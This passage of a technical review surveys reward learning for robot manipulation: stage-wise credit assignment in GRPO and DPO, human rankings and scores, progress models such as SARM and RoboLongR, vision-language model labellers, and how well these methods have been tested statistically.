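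GRAPE did much worse here than in the original experiments. It lowered π0.5's success in both simulators and improved OpenVLA's in SimplerEnv by only 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues had reported a 46% relative improvement over imitation in SimplerEnv, though their tests included different tasks.

No people took part in the labelling. For ManiSkill3, a program collected 50 pairs of attempts per task and labelled them using the simulator's rewards. The stage rules and costs rely on the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

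### Giving credit for partial completion

A policy can also learn from stages while it practises, without pairs of attempts. Many VLA projects use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the robot makes several attempts from the same starting scene. The program compares each attempt's result R with the group's average:

credit = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Every action in the attempt then receives this credit, so a late failure penalises all the good actions before it, as with DPO on whole attempts.

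*Temporal GRPO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula separately to each stage. Before training, a vision-language model proposes an ordered list of stages from the instruction and the first camera image. A second program turns the list into conditions that the simulator can check, such as whether the gripper is holding the object. During training, for each stage, the method compares only the attempts that entered it and gives the resulting credit only to the actions in that stage.

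Suppose the sponge arm makes eight attempts. Six achieve a grasp, and two of those go on to wipe the stain.

| Result | Attempts | Ordinary GRPO, all actions | Temporal GRPO, grasp | Temporal GRPO, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes the stain | 2 | +1.73 | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| Grasps but doesn't wipe | 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.71 |
| Doesn't grasp | 2 | −0.58 | −1.73 | none |

The four attempts in the middle row now receive positive credit for the grasp and negative credit for the push. If none of the eight attempts had wiped the stain, ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing because all the results would have been equal, but Temporal GRPO could still have learned to grasp.

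Zhou and colleagues trained policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with three runs per method. Temporal GRPO reached 75.8% success, compared with 68.8% for the best competing method and 46.4% for ordinary GRPO. A version that detected the same stages but added them up into one reward for the whole attempt reached 59.2%. Knowing how far each attempt got therefore helped, but assigning credit to the right actions helped more.

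In a separate test on long simulated tasks, the researchers measured how a single update affected each stage. They selected groups of attempts that completed the same early stages and then diverged. An ordinary GRPO update made the policy complete those early stages less often. A Temporal GRPO update hardly changed their completion rates and produced the largest improvement at the stage where the attempts had diverged. This is direct evidence that whole-attempt credit damages skills the robot already has.

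The lead over the best competing method was slightly smaller on the longest tasks (6.2 points) than on the shortest (8.3 points). If the methods differed only in credit assignment, we might expect a larger lead on the longest tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed order of stages can't represent branches, repeated steps or a return to an earlier stage.

Separating credit by stage can also reinforce the wrong behaviour when an early stage looks successful but spoils a later one. In the earlier example of the firm and loose grasps, Temporal GRPO would favour the firm grasp even if it caused the push to fail, because the failure affects only the credit for pushing. Ordinary GRPO would favour the loose grasp. Combining stage credit with whole-attempt credit might avoid both errors, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

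### Human rankings for cloth, rope and nuts

People's judgements are most useful when success is hard to define with rules. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DeformPAM*, trained real robot arms to sweep a pile of nuts into a T shape, arrange a rope in a circle and unfold a crumpled T-shirt. The policies were much smaller than a VLA and started from 200 to 400 demonstrated states per task. Each task took several moves, such as a sweep or a fling, and the policy chose where each move started or ended.

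At each new state, the policy proposed eight possible moves. A person marked the best move they could think of, then ranked the proposals, leaving the poorest ones unranked. If a person ranks all eight, one state yields 36 comparisons: 28 between the proposals and eight between the person's own move and each proposal. As with takeovers, the options share a starting state, which rules out stage misalignment. People labelled 200 states for the nuts, 100 for the rope and 146 for the T-shirt.

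Chen and colleagues trained a copy of the policy on these rankings with DPO and used it as a reward model. The original policy proposed eight moves, and the program chose the one whose probability had risen most from the original to the copy. They didn't let the copy control the robot because, with so little data, DPO made it forget some of what it had learned from the demonstrations. On the T-shirt task, using the copy to propose moves gave worse results than imitation alone.

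Over 20 trials per task, this improved the final shape or coverage on all three tasks. Imitating only the moves people had marked as best helped little on the nuts and the rope, which suggests that the rankings of worse moves carried useful information. A reward model trained directly on the rankings also did less well on those two tasks but worked well on the T-shirt. These comparisons isolate the value of human rankings better than most robot studies do. However, as with SEED, the person has to foresee how each move will affect later ones.

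### Scoring a peel

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies peeling, where quality is partly a matter of taste. A good peel is thin, long and continuous, but people may disagree about which of these matters most. An operator steered a physical robot arm through 150 peeling strokes on apples and 200 on potatoes, and a small policy learned to imitate them.

One expert then put the peel's thickness into one of six categories twice a second and gave each complete stroke a score from 0 to 9. The paper calls these labels preferences, although they are scores rather than comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model to predict a weighted mixture of the thickness and stroke labels. They froze the original policy and trained a small network to add corrections to its movements, giving more weight to the parts of the demonstrations with higher rewards.

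| Training | Apple: success | Apple: average score | Potato: success | Potato: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Tuned on thickness labels only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Tuned on overall scores only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Tuned on both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

Tuning on only one kind of label did no better than imitation and usually did worse, so the local and overall judgements seem to complement each other. But each figure comes from only five trials. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on apples runs from 23% to 88% with imitation and from 57% to 100% with both kinds of label. Any peel that scored above 3 counted as a success, including some that the scale describes as "short, thick", so the average score is a better guide to quality.

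Lin and colleagues also varied how often the reward changed. When every step in a stroke had the same reward, success was 40% on apples and 0% on potatoes. This fits the argument that a single judgement for many steps isn't enough, though frequent labelling takes a lot of work. If the apple and potato strokes took about 46 seconds each, the average for cucumber strokes, labelling them would have required thousands of thickness judgements.

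### Learning from success, time and corrections

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tunes a full-size VLA with RECAP, a method that uses a success or failure label for each attempt instead of human comparisons between attempts. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for successful attempts is minus the number of steps remaining.

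The program then estimates the *advantage* of a stretch of actions:

advantage = reward during the stretch + predicted value at its end − predicted value at its start

Suppose the sponge arm starts with a predicted value of −120. After 20 steps it has a good grasp, and the prediction rises to −60. The advantage of those steps is −20 − 60 + 120 = +40. The arm then spends 40 steps on a push that misses, and the prediction falls to −150. The advantage of the push is −40 − 150 + 60 = −130. Nobody has to define the stages, and the grasp gets credit even if the attempt eventually fails, but only if the value function assigns a higher value to states with a good grasp.

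RECAP trains the policy on all the data, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the policy is given the positive label so that it produces actions with a positive advantage. Human corrections are always labeled positive because RECAP assumes that experts correct the robot well. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mostly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own practice can improve subtler qualities such as speed.

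RECAP was tested on a physical two-armed robot that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, the two hardest tasks, it more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. None of the preference methods above has shown comparable reliability on tasks this long. However, no experiment has compared them with RECAP directly, and RECAP had far more pretraining data than DeformPAM or the peeling robot.

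The reward in RECAP covers only success and time. If two shirt folds both count as successes, the faster one scores higher, even if a customer would prefer the neater one. Developers can define success more strictly, but they have to know in advance what to include.

### Preferences in newer robot models

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid that works in shops, again using outcomes and human corrections. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) advises developers to keep failed attempts for training, but to use reinforcement learning from deployment only if they can run many autonomous trials safely.

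*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), like OHP-RL, treats corrections as comparisons. An operator who sees a mistake stops the robot, rewinds it to an earlier moment and demonstrates a better continuation. The failed movement and the correction form a preference pair with the same starting state. The operator assigns credit by choosing how far to rewind. If they rewind to just after the grasp, the rejected part contains only the push, so training doesn't penalise the grasp.

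DPO depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can widen that difference while making both the preferred and the rejected action less likely. The method also addresses this problem by adding a loss term that keeps both log-ratios near zero, and the policy continues to imitate the preferred actions. The developers used the method on four physical two-arm tasks, including one with a USB connector and one with a zip.

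Preferences can also change how a policy does a task it can already complete. *PrefPI* (2026) used 150 labelled attempts, in five rounds of 30, to make a pretrained policy complete a task nearly twice as fast. In tests on a physical robot, success stayed above 90% when the policy learned to move faster, take a detour or throw an object. But speed and distance are easy to measure, so these results don't show how well the method would learn a subtler preference.

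*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tries to reduce the labelling each new task needs. A model learns from labelled tasks to recognise which preference a demonstration expresses, then labels the demonstrations of a new task. On a physical robot, preferences carried over from pick-and-place to pushing, and from air hockey to billiards. When the researchers shuffled the inferred labels, the robot followed preferences poorly, so the benefit depended on each behaviour having the right label.

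## Can automatic progress scores replace human comparisons?

RECAP can credit individual movements without anyone comparing attempts. A *progress model* like the one in PACT, which estimates how much of the task is complete, can do the same if developers turn its estimate into a reward.

Progress models have produced strong results on physical folding and wiping tasks. They can replace human comparisons that only establish which attempt got further, but not comparisons of how well the robot did something, because a careful attempt and a clumsy one can make the same progress. Vision-language models can also compare attempts, but researchers have mostly tested policies trained on those comparisons on tasks that don't require a secure grasp.

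### Measuring progress by stage

The simplest progress label for a video frame is its position in the video, so a frame halfway through a successful attempt gets 0.5. ReWiND, a progress model from 2025, uses such labels. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that these labels become unreliable when the length of a task varies. When a robot folds T-shirts, a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

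For SARM, people watch the demonstrations and mark where each subtask starts and ends. Let ᾱₖ be the average share of an attempt that subtask k takes up, and let Pₖ₋₁ be the combined share of the subtasks before it. A frame that lies a fraction τ of the way through subtask k gets the label

y = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ · τ

Suppose reaching, grasping and pushing take up 40%, 20% and 40% of the average sponge attempt. In one attempt, reaching takes 80 steps, grasping 20 and pushing 20, so the grasp ends 83% of the way through. In another, they take 20, 10 and 70 steps, so the grasp ends 30% of the way through. SARM labels the end of the grasp 0.6 in both attempts.

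One network then learns to predict the stage from camera images and joint positions, and a second predicts progress within that stage. Some training sequences end with earlier frames played in reverse, so the model learns that progress can fall.

These reversed frames mattered only for the robot's own attempts. Without them, the model predicted progress in new human demonstrations just as accurately, but it correctly sorted only 30 of 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 35 for the full model and 27 for ReWiND. Successful demonstrations rarely go backwards, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how a model will score mistakes.

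### Using progress to choose what to imitate

Chen, Yu and colleagues used SARM to decide which parts of the demonstrations a policy should imitate. For each short stretch of a demonstration, the program calculates the gain in progress:

gain = progress at the end − progress at the start

A stretch with a negative gain gets a weight of 0, and one with a gain above a fixed threshold gets a weight of 1. In between, the weight rises linearly from two standard deviations below the average gain to two above it. If the average gain is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, a stretch that gains 0.01 gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting can also discard useful corrections, such as letting go of a badly held sponge to grasp it again.

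The researchers collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding data and used it to fine-tune π0, a vision-language-action model. They tested each policy 12 times starting with a flat shirt and 12 times starting with a crumpled one.

| Training | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all demonstrations | 8% | 0% |
| Imitating only demonstrations under two minutes | 58% | 0% |
| Weighting by ReWiND's scores | 50% | 25% |
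| Weighting by SARM's scores | 83% | 67% |

Discarding slow demonstrations alone produced much of the gain on flat shirts but none on crumpled ones, which require the robot to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to start folding. SARM's advantage over plain imitation is far too large to be due to chance, but its advantage over ReWiND is less certain with only 12 trials.

### One progress model for many tasks

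SARM needs new subtask markings for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 21 action types that recur across tasks, such as pushing, pulling and pouring. One network recognises the current action type, which determines how a second network combines its specialised parts to estimate progress.

The second network learns to predict −(T − t)/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the attempt. This equals t/T − 1, so SARM2 brings back the time-based label that SARM was designed to avoid. The stages now affect how the model computes its prediction, but not the value it is trained to predict.

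SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020 on demonstrations of ten tasks, 44% lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The paper's headline figure of an 80% reduction matches only the comparison with two general-purpose models that were not trained on these tasks.

One of those models is Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in 2026. It is based on a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters and learns from both progress labels and comparisons between trajectories. Progress labels put scores on a common scale but are hard to assign to failed attempts, because the last frame doesn't show a finished task. The model can still learn from these attempts through comparisons.

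In the SARM2 experiments, Robometer scored the robot's own attempts too high. Fine-tuning it on the ten tasks reduced its error from 0.093 to 0.043, still higher than ReWiND's. These experiments didn't test Robometer without its comparisons, so they don't show how much the comparisons helped.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then let a physical two-armed robot practise with different rewards. To adapt the progress model, people first annotated about 100 of the robot's attempts. After that, the robot practised for several rounds without new labels, though a person still had to reset the scene. In one task, similar to the sponge example, the robot had to grasp an eraser, steady a whiteboard with its other hand, wipe off all the letters and stop.

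| Reward during practice | Folding flat shorts | Folding crumpled shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Success or failure only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

Success labels alone brought almost no improvement, which fits the argument that a single verdict gives too little information about a long attempt. SARM2 did better than Robometer on all three tests, although each difference by itself could be due to chance.

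### Skipping a step that no longer shows

An unfinished task can look finished. For example, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not there is an object inside. If a robot has to put an object in a drawer, a progress model that relies on the current image may therefore reward the robot for closing the drawer while it is still empty.

*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a progress model to detect skipped steps by reordering events in demonstrations. It cuts a video into segments, swaps two neighbouring ones, and labels every frame from the first misplaced segment onwards as zero. In the version of the sponge task that requires cleaning fluid, "grasp, dip, wipe" could become "grasp, wipe, dip". The grasp would keep its normal label, but the wipe and the dip would get zero. The model also has a memory, so it can take into account events that are no longer visible.

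A second mechanism corrects the model while the robot practises. If an attempt fails but its score rose above 0.65 at some point, the program flags it. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, an update pushes all their scores towards zero, including those for any correct steps.

The model learned from demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and from 4,000 recordings of physical robots. Chen, Cao and colleagues then tested it on 18 other long simulated tasks, including watering plants, stacking cups and emptying a dishwasher. They started each task's policy from 20 demonstrations, then had it practise with the learned reward. The table shows average success, with 150 trials per task for the full method, ReWiND and imitation.

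| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% |
| RoboLongR without reordered segments | 24.3% |
| RoboLongR without correction after failures | 28.4% |
| RoboLongR without memory | 28.9% |
| RoboLongR without its training schedule for stages | 29.8% |

Reordering the segments contributed most. RoboLongR beat ReWiND by 14.2 percentage points on the nine tasks with strong physical prerequisites, and by 4.2 points on the nine with a more flexible order. We would expect this if the method helps the robot avoid skipping steps, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Removing the memory had a fairly small effect, perhaps because the model could still use the last 100 frames.

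The model might have learned from the swapped segments to detect video cuts instead of missing steps. A control test replaced segments with matching ones from other demonstrations, which creates cuts without changing the order. The average score fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 when the order was wrong. The cuts in the two tests weren't identical, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the model responds to order.

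Reordering can also teach the model to reject valid behaviour. A robot setting a table can put down either the fork or the knife first. A swap would give one of these orders a score of zero only because the demonstrator chose the other.

On four tasks with a physical arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, and ReWiND in 10. The largest gain was on the drawer task, where success rose from 20% to 70%.

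However, RoboLongR's reward can encourage a robot to delay finishing. The robot receives its progress score as a reward at every step, and when it succeeds, the attempt ends without a bonus. If the sponge arm has reached a score of 0.9, hovering there for 200 more steps earns a discounted total of about 78 points, while finishing in one step earns at most 1. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Rewarding the robot only for increases in its score would largely remove it, because a hovering arm would earn nothing.

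### Finding the stages in the reward

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, use a progress score to discover the stages of a task, so nobody has to mark them. The method represents each video frame as a graph of the objects and the distances between them. A network converts the graph into a list of numbers z, and learns to give similar lists to frames that show the same point in different demonstrations. The reward is higher when the scene is closer to the average final scene:

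reward = −‖z(current scene) − z(goal)‖

During a demonstration of a long task, this reward rises suddenly at certain points, such as when a box opens or a shoe lands inside it. The program treats these jumps as boundaries between subtasks and trains a separate reward model and policy for each subtask. The robot then runs the policies in order.

Protopapa and colleagues tested GORDON on seven simulated tasks, with 25 to 100 demonstrations each. The table compares GORDON with hand-written rewards. For the four long tasks, the researchers also split the hand-written reward into subtasks.

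| Task | GORDON | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matching objects to regions (2D) | 91% | 81% |
| Taking out an umbrella | 93% | 100% |
| Putting rubbish in a bin | 99% | 100% |
| Putting an item in a drawer (long) | 95% | 63% |
| Putting shoes in a box (long) | 82% | 69% |
| Taking shoes out of a box (long) | 56% | 41% |
| Emptying a container (long) | 65% | 24% |

GORDON averaged 74.4% on the four long tasks. A single hand-written reward for the whole task scored 0% on all four, so splitting the task was essential.

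Progress scores alone were not enough, though, because a scene that is almost right gets nearly the same score as one that is right. GORDON also gives the robot a bonus when a classifier detects that a subtask is complete. Without this bonus, the robot could usually open the shoe box, but it placed the first shoe only 2.5% of the time and never completed the task.

The experiments also used exact object positions from the simulator. A physical robot would have to estimate these positions, and its errors could shift the boundaries between subtasks. GORDON remained fairly stable when the researchers added errors of about a centimetre.

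### Letting a vision-language model compare

Another way to save human labour is to have a vision-language model make the comparisons. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with PEBBLE. The program shows the model two images from the robot's attempts and a sentence describing the goal. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks one or answers that it can't tell.

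Policies trained on these labels matched or outperformed those trained on scripted labels on six of seven tasks. The model was more often right when one image showed much more progress than the other, so it is reliable for large differences in progress but less so for the small differences that separate two similar grasps. Wang, Sun and colleagues used Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, which newer models have since surpassed, so the exact error rates matter less now than this pattern.

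On the sweeping task, the automatic labels led to better results than the scripted ones. The benchmark's reward includes points for grasping the cube, although the robot can push it into the hole without grasping it. The researchers suspect that these points misled the policy. The written goal used for the automatic labels mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole.

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model specifically to compare robot videos. A program generated expert, half-finished and random attempts at 45 Meta-World tasks, so the researchers could tell which video was better without asking anyone. On five new tasks, the model's choices matched the scripted labels 97.4% of the time. Policies trained on 100 of its labels per task averaged 71.0% success, compared with 62.9% for policies trained on scripted labels.

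The test questions were probably easy. The program sorted the attempts into two clusters and paired clips from different clusters, so the two clips often showed very different behaviour. We can't judge from high accuracy on such pairs how well the model would compare two similar pushes.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three to five images at once. Their reward model learns from the ranking through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three images with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

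[e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)] ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

Ranking four images gives six pairwise comparisons from one request. Katkuri and colleagues measured the policies' final success, but not how often the rankings were correct. The table shows averages over five runs. The last row is an oracle baseline, presumably trained with the benchmark's own reward.

| Labels | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
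|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, two requests each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one request each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Results varied so much between runs that the differences between the three kinds of label mean little. The large gap to the oracle on two tasks is more informative, because it shows that automatic labels can be far from sufficient even when the robot only has to close a door.

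The choice of images mattered more than the format of the question. In a small test on opening a drawer, with one ranking of three images per round, success averaged 27% when the program picked images at random and 93% when it picked images from different points in the task. To learn which direction counts as progress, a robot needs comparisons between early and late states, and opening a drawer requires it to learn little else. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict STAIR, which favours clips from the same stage.

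### Would these labellers notice a missed grasp?

If the gripper closes just beside the sponge, a person watching the video would probably see the mistake at once. None of these three studies tested whether an automatic labeller would detect it, and their designs give reasons to doubt that it would.

In RL-VLM-F and the ranking experiments, the researchers made the robot transparent in the Meta-World images so that the model would focus on the objects. A successful grasp and a near miss therefore look identical until the object moves. Even when the robot is visible, a single image may not show whether the fingers are holding the sponge or only touching it. Katkuri and colleagues report that the models they tried struggled with scenes involving grasping. They chose tasks that the models could judge, so their results don't cover picking things up.

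VLP compares videos that show the robot, which should help. But the program that made its training data ended a "half-finished" attempt when the simulator reported that the gripper was near the object. The model could learn that being near an object is better than moving randomly, and that finishing is better still, without learning to tell a firm grasp from a near miss. The model's labels were 90% accurate on closing a box with a lid and 95% accurate on picking objects from a bin. Both tasks involve grasping, but the researchers trained no policies on those labels and didn't report accuracy separately for failed grasps.

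A direct test would use pairs of clips that are identical until the gripper closes, around the object in one clip and beside it in the other. The labeller would have to choose between them before the object moves. Until someone runs such a test, it would be sensible to check the grasp another way, such as with a force sensor or by asking a person.

### What human comparisons still add

Progress labels leave out quality almost by design. If two demonstrators both wipe the stain, SARM assigns the same label to the end of the grasp in both recordings, even if one grip was firm and the other barely held. More training on these labels can't teach a model which grip people prefer.

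Weighting demonstrations by progress introduces a preference for speed. If reaching for a sponge counts for 0.4 of the task, a demonstrator who reaches it in 20 steps gains 0.2 every ten steps, while one who takes 80 steps gains 0.05. The faster movement gets at least as much weight, and usually more. This helps when slow demonstrations are clumsy, as they often were with T-shirts, but is harmful when the robot is carrying a full cup.

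Human comparisons are therefore most useful for judging attempts that make equal progress but differ in other ways, such as hygiene in the toast task or the look of an apple peel.

Progress scores and human comparisons could work well together, because a progress model can supply the order of the stages, which comparisons within a stage don't provide. The model could also be used to pair clips with similar scores, so that people don't spend time on comparisons where they would simply choose the later clip. The reward could then combine the increase in progress with a learned preference for how the robot carries out each stage. Developers would still have to decide how to weigh a better grasp against more progress, and some comparisons of complete attempts could help them do so.

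Progress models also depend on people for examples of success. SARM's T-shirt model used 700 recordings with marked subtasks, and RoboLongR needed 20 demonstrations for each new simulated task. Comparisons can work without demonstrations, as they did for the simulated backflip in 2017.

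## How well have these methods been tested with real people?

People made the 900 comparisons used to train that backflip, but in most later experiments on multi-stage tasks a program labelled the clips. The best evidence from people supports asking richer questions, and it comes from small tests on physical robots. The performance gains from matching stages and from stage-wise tuning have been shown only with labels from programs. These labels favour clips of later stages, much as people's seem to, but they don't reflect the confusion people can have when comparing clips.

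### How a program labels clips

The usual scripted teacher always picks the clip with the larger total reward, so Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to include less perfect ones. Their program prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · [ Σ γ^(H−t) · rₜ(A) − Σ γ^(H−t) · rₜ(B) ] )

where H is the number of steps in a clip and β sets how consistent the teacher is. A very large β gives a perfect teacher, and a β of zero gives coin tosses. Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

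- A noisy teacher has a β of 1, so it errs more often when the two totals are close.
- A careless teacher gives the wrong answer to a random 10% of queries.
- A short-sighted teacher has a γ of 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight.
- A skipping teacher gives no answer when both totals are below a threshold.
- A near-tie teacher calls two clips equal when their totals are close.

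The tests of these teachers covered two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method often did poorly with the noisy and careless teachers. Skipped queries and ties did much less harm, and on a four-legged walking task they led to better results than perfect labels.

### The program's own stage bias

A scripted teacher's answers depend on how the reward treats each stage. In the Meta-World task of pushing an object to a goal, the reward that Yu, Quillen and colleagues published has three levels:

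- before the arm holds the object: G
- while the arm holds it: 2G + 1 + 5C
- when the object reaches the goal: 10

G scores the gripper's position around the object and C scores how close the object is to the goal, each from 0 to 1. A step before the grasp therefore earns at most 1 point and a step after it earns at least 1, so any clip of pushing scores at least as high as any clip of reaching.

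Suppose each clip lasts ten steps. A good reach has a G of 0.4 and a poor one 0.2, so their totals are 4 and 2. Both pushes have a G of 0.8, but C is 0.3 in the good push and 0.1 in the poor one. Their totals are 41 and 31. For the near-tie teacher, *RIME* (2024) sets the threshold at a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. If the policy earns 2,500 points in 500 steps, the threshold for ten steps is 5.

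| Clips | Perfect teacher | Noisy teacher | Near-tie teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reach and poor push | Prefers the push | Prefers the push almost 100% of the time | Prefers the push |
| Good reach and poor reach | Prefers the good reach | Prefers the good reach 88% of the time | Calls them equal |
| Good push and poor push | Prefers the good push | Prefers the good push 99.995% of the time | Prefers the good push |

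The noisy teacher makes nearly all its mistakes on the two reaches. If people find clips from different stages harder to compare, as Luan and colleagues suggest, their mistakes would follow the opposite pattern. The near-tie teacher's threshold also rises as the policy improves, so the teacher gradually stops distinguishing good reaches from poor ones.

The pushing stage has a similar bias. C depends on where the object is, not on how the arm moves it, so a clumsy push near the goal can beat a careful push further away.

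The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on the reward's scale. McLean and colleagues describe the old Meta-World rewards, which reach about 1,200 per step. At that scale, a β of 1 would produce almost no mistakes.

Some Meta-World tasks lack such a sharp jump. The two in B-Pref are pressing a button, which needs no grasp, and sweeping an object into a hole, whose reward has no separate bonus for holding the object. Even B-Pref's imperfect teachers therefore haven't been tested on a task that requires a grasp before a push.

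### Who supplied the labels?

The table covers the main studies. It includes one new method, from *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for labels from people who disagree.

| Study | Who judged | Number of judgements | Tasks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Human labellers, including a researcher on two tasks | 700 comparisons per task | 8 simulated, none with grasping | 1 run |
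| Kim and colleagues | The researchers | 100 or 500 comparisons per manipulation dataset | 2 simulated manipulation tasks | 8 runs |
| PrefMoE | 10 annotators | Labels from an earlier study | 5 simulated manipulation tasks | 5 runs |
| Torne and colleagues | Human annotators | 295 pairs on the toast task | 4 physical | 20 trials per policy |
| DeformPAM | People | Rankings in 100 to 200 states per task | 3 physical | 20 trials |
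| SEED | One person | A rating for each proposed skill | 3 physical | 2 training runs |
| Lin and colleagues | One expert | Scores for 150 or 200 strokes, plus thickness labels | Peeling apples and potatoes, physical | 5 trials |
| Gao and colleagues | A program, plus people on two tasks | 100 or 200 comparisons | 8 simulated | 5 runs |
| Taranovic and colleagues | A program, plus ten people on two tasks | 50 or 500 comparisons, or 50 per person | 10 simulated manipulation tasks | 10 runs |
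| MENTOR | A program, plus people on two tasks | About 180 to 2,800 labels in one test | 6 simulated | 1 run per task with human labels |
| PEBBLE | A program | Up to 50,000 comparisons | 6 simulated manipulation tasks | 10 runs |
| Luan and colleagues | A program | 500 to 10,000 comparisons on door opening | 7 simulated manipulation tasks | 5 runs on door opening |
| GRAPE | A program | 30 selected attempts | 30 physical | 10 trials per task |
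| STARE-VLA | A program | 50 pairs per task in one simulator | 8 simulated | Best checkpoint |

Human judgements directly support the gains from comparing named qualities, ranking possible moves, rating skills and scoring peels. All four methods were tested on physical robots, but on few tasks and sometimes with only one labeller. Methods that assign credit to particular moments have less human evidence, since Gao and colleagues and Taranovic and colleagues each used human labels on only two tasks.

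STAIR and STARE-VLA report higher success rates, but neither result is based on human judgements. STAIR's researchers compared earlier and later clips themselves, but did not train any policies on those comparisons.

### What can 20 trials show?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. For a success rate p in n trials, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

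which here runs from 48% to 85%. A competing method with 10 successes has an interval from 30% to 70%, so the first method's lead could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%, researchers would need about 90 trials per method. For 70% and 60%, they would need about 360.

Twenty trials are enough to distinguish two methods when the difference between them is very large. On the toast task, Torne and colleagues reported 70% success with freeform preferences and 10% with overall preferences. If these are 14 and 2 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence intervals are 48% to 85% and 3% to 30%, which don't overlap.

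Repeated trials of one policy don't show how the results would change with different labellers or another training run. Simulated studies usually repeat the training, and the results can vary widely. For example, Gao and colleagues' average of 46.8% on closing a box with 100 labels, over five runs, has a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 65%.

### Can a robot succeed with the wrong reward?

A policy can also score well when it is trained on a useless reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded attempts at simulated tasks. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the average reward, and trained policies as usual. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over three runs. Scales differ between rows.

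| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Running robot, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, mixed tasks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ball in a medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

The algorithm behind these results imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. If every reward is zero, every action gets the same weight, so the algorithm imitates all the data equally. That works well when the recordings are good. The maze recordings show a ball moving between random places, so the policy needs a reward to learn which place is the goal.

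High success is weak evidence of an accurate reward unless the same algorithm does badly with a trivial reward, such as a constant. Low success can be more informative. On one set of hopping data, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward did about as well as the true one. On the same data, the standard reward model trained on Kim and colleagues' human labels scored 12, compared with 83 for the true reward. The two studies used different learning algorithms, but a bad learned reward can apparently produce worse results than a constant one.

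Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL for their main experiments because of this problem. Taranovic and colleagues included plain imitation in their comparison, and preferences added about 5 percentage points over it with 50 labels and 21 with 500.

### What would be better to measure?

Success rates for each stage would show where a policy fails. Suppose one robot grasps the sponge 90% of the time and then pushes it correctly in 55% of those cases, while another has the two rates reversed. Both complete the task about half the time, but the first needs better feedback on pushing and the second on grasping.

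Researchers can also test how often a reward model predicts new human choices, but they should report clips from the same stage separately. Suppose a task has four equally common stages, the clips are paired at random, and people always prefer the later stage. A reward model that knows only the order of the stages is right on all the mixed pairs and guesses on the rest:

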